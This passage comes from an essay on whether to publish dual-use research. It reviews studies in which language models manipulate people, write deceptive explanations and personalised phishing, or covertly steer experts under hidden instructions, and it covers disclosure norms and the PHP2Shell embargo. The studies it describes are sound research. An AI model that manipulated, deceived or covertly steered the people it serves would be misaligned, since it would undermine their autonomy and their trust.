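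In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they did not. But the request often made no clear difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model changed minds more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the version asked to manipulate was better only at strengthening views that people already held.

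The exception was health, where only the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. The cards for this task took the form of reviews by other users, which may have been unusually convincing.

Some of the manipulative techniques may have backfired. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country may poorly predict results in another.

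The trial gives some support to Sabour and colleagues' finding that extra tactics add little. It is weaker evidence about harmful outcomes, because it counts any change of mind in the model's direction, whether evidence or manipulation produced it. Someone who moves imaginary savings from a risky fund to a safe one may well be better off. Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm, since they designed three of the four options to be bad for the person choosing.

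Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols and other materials, including the policies and the text of the cards, and they aim to release their data, so that other developers can test other models in the same way. Such testing also matters to their own company, which has set a threshold for how manipulative a model can be before it needs extra safeguards. They do not discuss in the body of the paper whether the materials could help a manipulator.

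### Misleading explanations and personalised phishing

Chatbots often explain their answers, and a good explanation can make a wrong answer look right. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam-style questions, each with an answer from an AI and a short explanation. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. A language model had written the explanations, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers.

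In about 65% of cases, people said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers less than right ones, with averages of 4.47 and 5.76. People may have relied on the explanation because they did not know the answer.

The subject also mattered. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones in biology and medicine. This is worrying because patients usually can't check medical answers either. Fan and colleagues measured trust but not whether anyone would have acted on it. They had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so people saw better explanations than a model produces on average.

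The most effective explanations resembled expert advice, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and sympathy were generally less effective. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings about facts, and it suggests that people who watch for emotional pressure may miss the more effective kind of persuasion.

Fan and colleagues published their findings because withholding them would leave vulnerabilities unexamined and make it harder to design safer systems, but they limited what they released. They wrote that they would avoid releasing tools, prompts or templates that would directly help someone produce deceptive explanations. This does not quite match their open science statement, where they wrote that the appendix shows the prompt used in the experiment. They made the survey's structure and some sample questions public, but kept the responses private to protect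 participants.

Phishing messages appear to come from a trustworthy sender and are meant to get people to open a link or give away information. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated messages that a language model had written using varying amounts of information about their jobs. People said they would open the links in 32% of the messages written with the least information and 43% of those written with the most. But they became suspicious when a personal detail did not fit their work.

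Personalisation mattered more for the fraudulent messages than for the political conversations, but the two tasks are quite different. A fraudulent message has to look as if its sender knows the recipient, while a political argument can be convincing whoever hears it.

The participants knew that the messages were fake, so the percentages do not show how many would have opened a link in a real inbox. Francia and colleagues chose this design to avoid deceiving people at work. By contrast, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users without telling them.

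Francia and colleagues withheld participants' data, messages that mentioned real workplaces and ready-to-use prompts. But for transparency, they printed the study's prompt with the personal details left blank. They thought the remaining risk was worth taking because the results could help defenders train staff to check and report suspicious messages.

### Experts who follow honest advice

Most of the people in these trials were making choices outside their own field, and experts might be harder to sway. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), gives reason to doubt the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what.

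According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study, the specialists spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They had to estimate the benefits of an advice programme for an imaginary farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. This involved four choices about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the assistant would favour. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

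The specialists chose the option that the assistant favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the assistant's. Yet when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the assistant's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the assistant.

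This case falls between persuasion and manipulation. The assistant's arguments were honest, but the specialists did not know that it had been assigned a side, and rational persuasion should be open about its goals. Either option was defensible, so there was no obvious harm from the outcome. Following a capable assistant may even be sensible when a decision is close. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the specialists had been convinced or had simply gone along with the assistant.

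A company that wanted a particular answer could choose the assistant's side for profit instead of by coin flip. Someone checking the conversation for lies or emotional pressure might not find any, and the expert might sincerely say that the decision was their own.

Anthropic published the paper on its own website, with a shorter account for general readers. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but KIberblick reports that they did so only after 17 participants had started. This is a weakness because researchers register plans to show that they did not choose their method after seeing the results. The late registration is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 86% versus 50%.

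### Why the teams made different choices

Sabour and colleagues thought that the public needed to know about the vulnerability, as did Fan and colleagues. But Sabour and colleagues treated the prompts as part of the scientific record, while Fan and colleagues treated them as a tool that someone might misuse.

Sabour and colleagues' argument about risk is more useful to other researchers because evidence can test it. If a sophisticated prompt does no more harm than a simple one, publishing it adds little risk. Their own evidence is weak because the groups were small and even the simpler chatbot used an elaborate prompt, but the larger trial by Akbulut and colleagues also suggests this. Sabour and colleagues' argument about reproducibility is less consistent. They made only the prompts freely available, but other researchers need the code and data to check the analysis just as they need the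 prompts to repeat the experiment.

Fan and colleagues rank combinations of tone, evidence and reasoning by how much misplaced trust they produce. Withholding the prompt would protect very little, because anyone who has read the ranking can ask a chatbot for an explanation in the most effective style. If the ranking is dangerous, they would have had to withhold part of the finding, which they thought the public needed.

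Akbulut and colleagues' reason for openness is easiest to defend when the material is a test. A developer can use a test to find out whether a new model manipulates people, and a fraudster has less use for a questionnaire and a set of cards. The reason is harder to apply to effective manipulative instructions, even though a tester might want those too.

The teams' practices differed less than their reasons suggest. Sabour and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Francia and colleagues all report printing a prompt in some form, although the last two also describe withholding prompts as a safeguard. Readers who want to repeat an experiment need to see what the researchers asked the model to do, and it is hard to print enough for them without also helping people who want to exploit the weakness.

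The conversations may deserve more attention than the prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor on this kind of data, records of what a chatbot wrote and how far each person then changed their mind. The benefit depends on the method and the amount of data. Training chatbots directly to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no clear gain, but the predictor, trained on more than six times as many, made small open models considerably more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues have fewer than 7,000 conversations, which on that evidence may be too few to help a manipulator much, but anyone could pool several such collections. Removing names would protect the participants' privacy but would not make the data less useful for training a persuader.

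## What publication gives to those who would misuse a finding

Sabour and colleagues printed their manipulative prompts partly because they thought a manipulator would gain little from them. To judge this well, a team has to consider both the readers who would misuse a finding and those who could protect people from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls these readers attackers and defenders, and breaks the judgement into parts that a researcher can examine one at a time. In the gambling case, an attacker might be a bookmaker that wants lapsed customers back, and a defender might be a clinic, a regulator or the company that runs the chatbot.

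Shevlane and Dafoe ask only whether publication increases or reduces the harm from deliberate misuse. They set aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. A team could therefore conclude that its paper would help attackers more than defenders and still have good reasons to publish it.

### What attackers gain

An attacker gains nothing from a paper that tells them what they would have known anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the chance that someone would have had the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it alone or get it from another attacker. For example, one able fraudster can sell a script to hundreds of others who could not have written it.

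A large bookmaker has years of customer records and can test different messages on its customers every day, so it may well have found the effective wording already, while a fraudster working alone probably has not.

An attacker must also be able to use the research. This depends partly on whether attackers read and understand such papers, and partly on how much of what they need the papers contain. The gambling team's wording is almost enough by itself, but anyone using the relapse predictor also needs twenty messages from each person.

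Attackers can sometimes use knowledge that researchers meant for defence. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, notes that research on screening tools can also help offenders evade them. Similarly, if the gambling team built a filter to block messages likely to cause a relapse, a bookmaker with a copy could run it on a thousand draft adverts and send the ones it blocked.

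### Why people of middling ability gain most

The attackers who gain most from a paper can apply its findings but could not have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". In the gambling case, a data scientist at a large betting company is above the zone, and someone who can't run a program is below it, at least for the predictor. A marketer who earns a commission for each gambler sent to a betting site may be inside it, because they could follow the paper's instructions but could not have recruited the participants or run the study.

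Some publications help a wider range of attackers than others. Even very capable attackers learn something from a paper if only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery. A release that includes a ready-to-use tool also helps people with almost no skill.

Different parts of a release also help different people. A new insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it. Code is more useful to people with less skill, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A team that publishes its paper but withholds its code will therefore hinder amateurs much more than experts.

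Since 2020, language models have probably increased both the number of people who can apply a published finding and the number who can do without it. Someone who can't program can ask a chatbot to turn a paper's method into code, or to write persuasive messages without reading any paper. Publication now adds less to an attacker's ability to write manipulative messages, because a chatbot will often produce them on request. It may add more to an attacker's ability to predict who will relapse, because a chatbot can build a predictor from published data but can't supply the records of who relapsed.

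### What defenders gain

Defenders may also know about a weakness before a paper reports it. A paper can give them an idea for a defence, or it can alert them to a problem. An alert is valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. For example, regulators already know that gamblers relapse, but they might need a paper to learn that a chatbot can predict a relapse from twenty messages.

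The alert helps only if people respond to it, an effective repair exists, and the repair is cheap enough to distribute widely. Software does well on all three. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in door locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in his own field, computer security.

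Publishing some knowledge mainly helps attackers, because there is almost no defence for it to improve. In the 1960s, a paper on enriching uranium would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped anyone protect themselves from one.

The chatbot's owner could block the gambling team's wording centrally in an afternoon, but the same words would still work in an email, a text message or a phone call.

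### Why publication may help defence less in AI

AI systems do things that normally take a person, such as talking, writing and playing poker. Misuse of AI therefore tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of trust in a familiar voice, which criminals exploited by imitating a chief executive on the phone.

Some researchers propose to "warn society" about such misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may make people distrust true information too. A later study, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, suggests that a warning may also be too weak.

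Attackers can train their systems to evade software that detects AI-generated content. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that the defenders are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and would probably have made the discovery themselves. They tentatively conclude that publication will be "net negative" for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. They base this on comparisons between fields, and do not estimate the fraction or count how often papers have led to attacks or repairs.

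Their argument about social habits applies strongly to exploitable human vulnerabilities, which are by definition features of people. The argument about who already knows may favour publication. In the gambling case, the likely attacker is a large bookmaker with the data and the analysts, while the defenders are clinics and regulators with few machine learning researchers. The regulator would learn far more from a paper than the bookmaker would, so publication might help defence, provided the regulator can act on what it learns.

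*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reviews the same dispute for AI systems that carry out research. It accepts that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access may speed up countermeasures, but expresses doubt that the benefits of openness outweigh the harms for some risks, especially biological ones. It suggests giving different people different degrees of access.

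### Hagendorff's criteria for forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff starts from the danger of a result rather than the balance between attackers and defenders. He calls knowledge "forbidden" when it is too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, and considers only cases where making it public could have dangerous consequences. He thinks no knowledge is forbidden in itself, because the danger depends on the society that receives it.

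He proposes five criteria. The table applies them to the gambling team's wording.

| Criterion | What it asks | The wording |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Does it affect individuals or whole societies, and how badly? | Individuals, some of whom could lose their savings |
| Imminence | Can people use the knowledge now or only in the distant future? | Now |
| Ease of access | Is the knowledge on sale, or secret and hard to obtain? | Free to anyone once the team prints it |
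| Skill | Can a beginner obtain it, or only an expert? | A beginner can copy it |
| Awareness | Could people foresee or notice the misuse? | Easy to foresee, hard to notice in private messages |

Hagendorff adds other questions, such as whether anyone could trace the source of the harm and whether the victims could get redress. He sets no weights or threshold, so two reviewers could give a result the same scores and still disagree about publishing it. The five criteria also leave out what defenders would gain. They are more useful for deciding which results need a careful look than for deciding what to do with them.

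Hagendorff lists eight grades of availability, from a mere idea to a ready-made product, so a team has more options than publishing or staying silent. Two releases of the same grade can still differ a lot. Code is harder to use if the team removes the comments or leaves out the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Hagendorff also warns of "deskilling", in which other people turn published methods into free websites and simple programs, so a technique that once needed an expert may need only a web browser a year later. Even if a team withholds a finished product, someone else may make one.

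### A poker program withheld and a simulator released

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Pluribus, a program that beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They released it only as pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that people can read but a computer can't run. Hagendorff quotes their explanation that the "risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". They wanted to protect poker players and the companies that run online games.

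Pluribus could be dangerous without finding a psychological weakness in its opponents. People playing poker for money online can't see who or what they are playing against. The full program would have been almost enough to cheat with, and many people with modest skills had an obvious reason to want it. Shevlane and Dafoe's account of the Goldilocks zone supports the decision to publish pseudocode instead. Pseudocode gives other scientists the main ideas and leaves amateurs with a lot of work, though it would not stop an expert for long.

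Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, made the opposite choice with a program that imitates a person being persuaded. They first had GPT-5, a language model, argue with volunteers, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Most studies ask for ratings only before and after the conversation. In the 84 conversations the researchers sorted by pattern, about half of the people barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs early and then partly reverted.

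The simulator contains a small network of linked beliefs. Someone who thinks short videos damage attention, for example, is more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims. Equations then strengthen or weaken the beliefs those claims concern, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

A language model judging human-likeness gave the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100, real people's 80, and those of an ordinary chatbot playing a person about 65. These scores make the simulator sound better than it is. The judge was not human and scored only 50 conversations of each kind. When the researchers compared the simulated people's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the average error was nearly the same for the simulator (0.143) and the ordinary chatbot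 (0.145). The simulator also leaves out much of what persuades people in life, including trust built over time and threats to their identity.

A manipulator could still use such a program to test thousands of messages and send real people only the best ones. Ordinary chatbots are bad practice targets because they are too easily persuaded. In one test, a chatbot's belief score rose from 0.03 to 0.92 against a persuader that only asserted its position. A system trained on that target might learn tactics that fail on people. Moore and colleagues' simulator was swayed less by a persuader that only repeated itself than by one that argued properly. This partly solves the problem for manipulators, and also for developers who want to check a chatbot for manipulation without exposing volunteers to it.

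Moore and colleagues acknowledge that research on persuasion is dual-use. They write that anyone who uses their work to make a system more persuasive should add safeguards, such as human oversight and limits on tactics. They also put all their code and data online, with a public demonstration, and released the code under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use and change the code for almost any purpose, so the safeguards they recommend are not binding.

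Poker players' money thus got more protection than people's beliefs. The difference is partly reasonable, because Pluribus could win money without further work, while the simulator is an imperfect measuring instrument that covers 27 debating topics. But Moore and colleagues also released their data-collection platform, which someone less cautious could use to build a more accurate simulator.

### An illustration: silence, publication and private notice

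A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the main factors interact. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real finding.

Suppose *N* people would misuse a finding if they knew it, and each would harm *h* people. If the team said nothing, a share *q* of the *N* would still know it, and they would harm *qNh* people.

If the team publishes, all *N* know. But publication may also prompt a repair, meaning a change in people, products or rules that makes the vulnerability harder to exploit. If the repair prevents a share *f* of the harm, *Nh*(1 − *f*) people are still harmed. Publication is better than silence when

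*Nh*(1 − *f*) < *qNh*, which simplifies to *f* > 1 − *q*.

The team could instead tell only those who can make the repair. Attackers who would not have known about the finding without publication would still not know about it. If the private notice leads to a repair that prevents a share *g* of the harm, *qNh*(1 − *g*) people are harmed.

The table uses *N* = 100 and *h* = 50, with the assumption that publication prompts a fairly strong repair (*f* = 0.5) and private notice prompts a weak one (*g* = 0.1).

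| Choice | People harmed if *q* = 0.8 | People harmed if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Publication | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Private notice | 3,600 | 900 |

If 80% of attackers would know of the finding anyway, publication is better than silence as long as it prevents more than 20% of the harm. If only 20% would know, it has to prevent more than 80%. The same paper and repair can therefore reduce harm in the first case and increase it in the second.

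If private notice and publication led to equally strong repairs, private notice would do less harm, as long as some attackers would not otherwise have known of the finding. The case for publishing therefore depends on publicity producing a stronger repair, perhaps because a company can ignore a letter more easily than a newspaper. If 80% of attackers would have known anyway (*q* = 0.8) and the repair after private notice prevents 10% of the harm (*g* = 0.1), the repair after publication has to prevent more than 28% (*f* > 0.28) for publishing to do less harm.

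The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer. Publicity may attract people who had never thought of misusing the finding. If 60 more attackers joined the original 100, publication would leave 4,000 people harmed, the same number as silence would at *q* = 0.8. The sum also leaves out timing, which matters because attackers may read a paper the day it appears, while a new law may take years.

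It also treats all attackers as equally harmful. Suppose the 80 attackers who would know anyway are well-equipped firms that harm 60 people each, and the other 20 are amateurs who harm 10 each. Silence protects only 200 people out of 5,000, so publication is better if the repair prevents more than 4% of the harm. If each amateur harmed more people than each firm did, silence would look much better.

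Defenders might also discover the problem on their own, which would make silence less harmful than the calculation suggests. Privately notifying whoever can fix the problem could backfire if they are also the likely attacker, as a bookmaker might be. The calculation also leaves out accidental harm, such as a developer unintentionally training a manipulative chatbot, and the scientific value of the result. It is mainly useful for showing a team which guesses its decision depends on.

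### What Cambridge Analytica took from published research

All of this assumes that people who want to misuse research read it and act on it. The best-known example involving personality research is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), describes what happened.

In late 2013 or early 2014, the firm learned of University of Cambridge research showing that Facebook Likes could predict personality. It wanted to sell voter profiles to American campaigns, so it contacted academics connected with the research. It reached an agreement with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the university who had not written the original studies but had experience with Facebook data.

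The firm had an idea and a method from the papers, but it lacked data. Kogan already had a Facebook app, which became valuable in April 2014, when Facebook announced that apps would lose access to information about users' friends but gave existing apps another year. The firm and its parent spent more than $500,000 on the project, including payments to survey companies that recruited Americans to answer questions.

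About half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then told people that it would not download their names or any other identifiable information. This was false, because the app collected the number that links each user to a profile. By the end, Kogan and the firm had data from at least 250,000 users and 50 million of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the users' Likes and survey answers, used it to score the friends' personalities, and matched the scores to voter records.

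The FTC later found that Cambridge Analytica had used deceptive practices. The firm never answered the complaint, so nobody tested the whole account in a contested hearing. National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains that the FTC's rules then allowed the agency to treat the alleged facts as established.

The firm had money, clients and staff who could run standard software, but it seems to have needed other people's research to recognize how useful Likes were. The published work was far from sufficient, though. Without Kogan's app and Facebook's one-year grace period, the firm would have had a method but very few people to use it on.

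It is less clear that the project worked. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents and told Parliament in a letter that the firm relied mainly on standard methods from free software libraries. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were telling the public.

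The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, including in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had. It found that the firm took no part in the UK's referendum on EU membership beyond some early enquiries. The belief that it took part has lasted, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* still lists Vote Leave among the campaigns the firm worked on.

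Published research prompted a firm to collect personal data from tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom had never used the app. That was a serious harm whether or not it changed any votes. Nobody has shown that the personality scores decided an election, and the ICO's findings make it seem unlikely that they were accurate enough to have much effect. The evidence therefore supports a smaller claim than the one Hagendorff made in 2019, that many negative effects, such as election rigging, could not have happened if the scientists had kept this research to themselves.

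The FTC and the ICO even disagree about what prompted Kogan's method. The FTC wrote that research by others at Cambridge had inspired it, while the ICO thought it had grown out of his own earlier work. If the ICO is right, keeping the Psychometrics Centre's original studies unpublished would not have stopped Kogan from building the model, though it might have stopped the firm from looking for him.

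### How much targeting changes what people do

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested a related method on real customers. In the largest experiment, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected women by Likes that tend to go with being outgoing or reserved. They then showed each group adverts designed either for its own personality or for the opposite one.

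Of the 390 purchases, 238 came from women who had seen an advert that matched their personality and 152 from women who had seen one that did not. The groups were of similar size, so a matching advert made a purchase about 1.5 times as likely. The groups did not differ in how often they clicked.

The increase is large as a ratio, but it amounts to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matching advert, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. The comparison also overstates the benefit of targeting, because few advertisers would deliberately choose a mismatched advert. In another experiment, the researchers compared an advert written for introverts with a games company's usual one, and installations of the game rose from 0.32% to 0.37%.

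Small effects can still be profitable. In the beauty campaign, the adverts designed for outgoing women cost £15.93 per customer won when shown to reserved women and £8.32 when shown to outgoing women. Matz and colleagues warn that a casino could aim its adverts at people with traits linked to pathological gambling. If a casino got the same increase as the beauty retailer, which is only a guess, it would gain about 530 customers for every 10 million people it reached. Some of those customers might lose their homes, even though the average effect per person reached would be close to zero.

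Other researchers questioned whether personality explained the results. Facebook's software shows adverts to people it predicts are likely to respond, so the groups may have differed in ways other than personality. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original team agreed that this could threaten such studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

Later work has not settled how much targeting adds. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, across studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles had more influence than messages it had not personalised. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes some research on political targeting as "more muted and conditional" than campaigners believe. According to *On the conversational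 persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars accept that targeting is persuasive, although critics doubt its basic assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger trial, tailoring added very little.

If the effect a paper reports is weak, attackers have less to gain from it, but companies and lawmakers also have less reason to pay for a fix. A team that exaggerates its result to get their attention also advertises it to attackers.

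### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. This differs from the argument that attackers already know, which Wang and Kosinski made about companies and governments that could read traits from faces. Withholding a result takes nothing from attackers who already know it, but if another group is only about to publish, attackers don't know it yet, and whether they learn it still depends on someone's decision to publish.

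Hagendorff gives two replies to the argument that others will publish a finding anyway. He first argues that moral behaviour is contagious, so whether one team holds back influences whether others do. The studies he cites include work on household solar panels and diets, which is indirect evidence about scientists competing for credit. His second and stronger reply is that discoveries are not inevitable, so the most anyone can say is that others might publish.

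The chance that someone else will soon publish the same finding is often lower than it feels. Suppose four other groups could make the gambling team's discovery, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Another group would probably publish the result that year, but the team would be wrong to treat this as certain.

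Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard the argument that someone else will publish anyway. They tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Researchers who ask this take responsibility for the policy they are jointly following. If five groups each reason that one of the others will publish, all five publish, and each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed little.

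This is a good way to choose a publication norm, but it is harder for a single team to follow. If a rival's paper is due next week, withholding the team's own result protects people for only a week, even if the rule would work well when everyone followed it. The rule also has no effect on a company that studies its own customers and never publishes.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse, that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Ten small steps can add up to a method for which no single author feels responsible. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that even a minor improvement to programs that break into computers, with no scientific novelty, is alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. But *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* gives a case where the excuse seems sound. Offenders already routinely remove the hidden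 data that shows where an image came from, so a paper that describes the practice tells them almost nothing new. A paper should be judged by whether it makes misuse cheaper or easier for anyone, which a result can do without being new.

Authors seldom discuss in print how their findings could help those who would misuse them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on language models that carry out cyberattacks. About nine in ten described precautions to keep the programs from doing damage during the research, but only two said outright that their progress also increased the potential for abuse. Some authors withheld their full source code but printed the offensive prompts.

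Even when someone else publishes, a delay can help if defenders use it. Suppose the gambling team holds its result back for six months and tells the chatbot's owner and a few clinics. The owner might block the wording and the clinics might warn patients before the rival paper appears. If the team tells nobody, the clinics will learn of the problem on the same day as the bookmakers.

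## Coordinated disclosure in computer security

If the gambling team wanted to tell a few defenders first, it could borrow the procedure that computer security researchers use for coordinated disclosure. It usually has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and explains how to reproduce it.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
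3. The two agree on an embargo, often of 90 days, during which neither will make the flaw public.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix.
5. The maker releases the fix with a public notice that describes the flaw and credits the researcher.

Handling a vulnerability report takes more work than it seems. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Its security team does not judge a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the flaw, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

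Researchers usually publish when the embargo ends, even if the maker has no fix, so the maker can't delay forever. Credit for finding the flaw gives researchers a reason to wait.

A flaw in shared code can affect dozens of software makers. If one patched early, attackers could study its patch and attack the other makers' customers. The finder may therefore ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, to notify all the makers and arrange a common release date.

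Coordinated disclosure is hard to do quietly. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls helping him gather the vendors who had to fix it. The patches revealed little about the flaw, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. Thirteen days after the patches came out, a security firm accidentally published the details.

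### Why researchers set a deadline

In the 1990s, many researchers reported software flaws privately and then waited while the maker did nothing. Some began to publish every detail at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. They called this full disclosure, and argued that attackers might already know about a flaw and that only embarrassment made companies act. The companies wanted researchers to keep quiet, at least until a patch was ready. In 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft called full disclosure "information anarchy".

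The disclosure deadline was a compromise that gave software makers time to fix a flaw and left researchers free to publish afterwards. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, popularized a 90-day limit starting in 2014.

Some evidence suggests that publicity makes companies act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that once a flaw was public, a software vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The flaws were not made public at random, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

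The prospect of publicity should also speed up repairs. In an economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), a software maker typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and a shorter embargo pushes it to work faster. This supports the previous section's assumption that publicity leads to a stronger repair than private notice does (*f* greater than *g*), at least for software.

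### How the PHP embargo broke

In 2024, a PHP developer noticed signs of a flaw in how the language handles running out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team developed several possible fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. The Foundation, which pays some of the developers, has since called the delay "a structural failure".

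In 2026, OpenAI gave open-source projects access to its restricted security models, and a firm called Calif audited PHP under that programme. On August 11, Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and a third company, Wiz, followed on August 24. The fix became the Foundation's top priority. A deadline might have hurried the developers in 2024, but proof that the flaw was dangerous may have mattered more.

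Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that those involved kept the PHP flaw secret because AI models can quickly turn a newly found flaw into an attack. The secret held for ten weeks. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers of this flaw and a related one began to circulate online. The forum user who broke the embargo had not known about it, according to *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware).

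An OpenAI researcher recalled in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) that people immediately began hunting for the flaws. The PHP developers moved the release up by a day. Calif then mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. On the morning of October 21, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

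Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that attacks had already begun. The Foundation had found no working exploit in public, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempted attacks as early as October 17. Both accounts could be true, since an attempt can fail and an attacker can keep a working method private.

Lorenc also said that after one of the researchers mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming, his own team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes that a "hint is a disclosure in skilled hands".

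Governments and companies took sites offline while they patched them, including more than 30 government services in the UK. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the response worked.

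The case also casts doubt on the usual length of an embargo. Waiting 90 days makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. The PHP flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, yet three groups reported the problem within two weeks of one another, probably because all of them had powerful new tools. Flaws in software that fewer people audit may stay hidden for longer. But when many people get the same tool at once, a long history without discovery is weak evidence that a flaw will stay hidden, and the share of attackers who would know about it anyway (*q*) may rise quickly.

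### What changes when the flaw is in people

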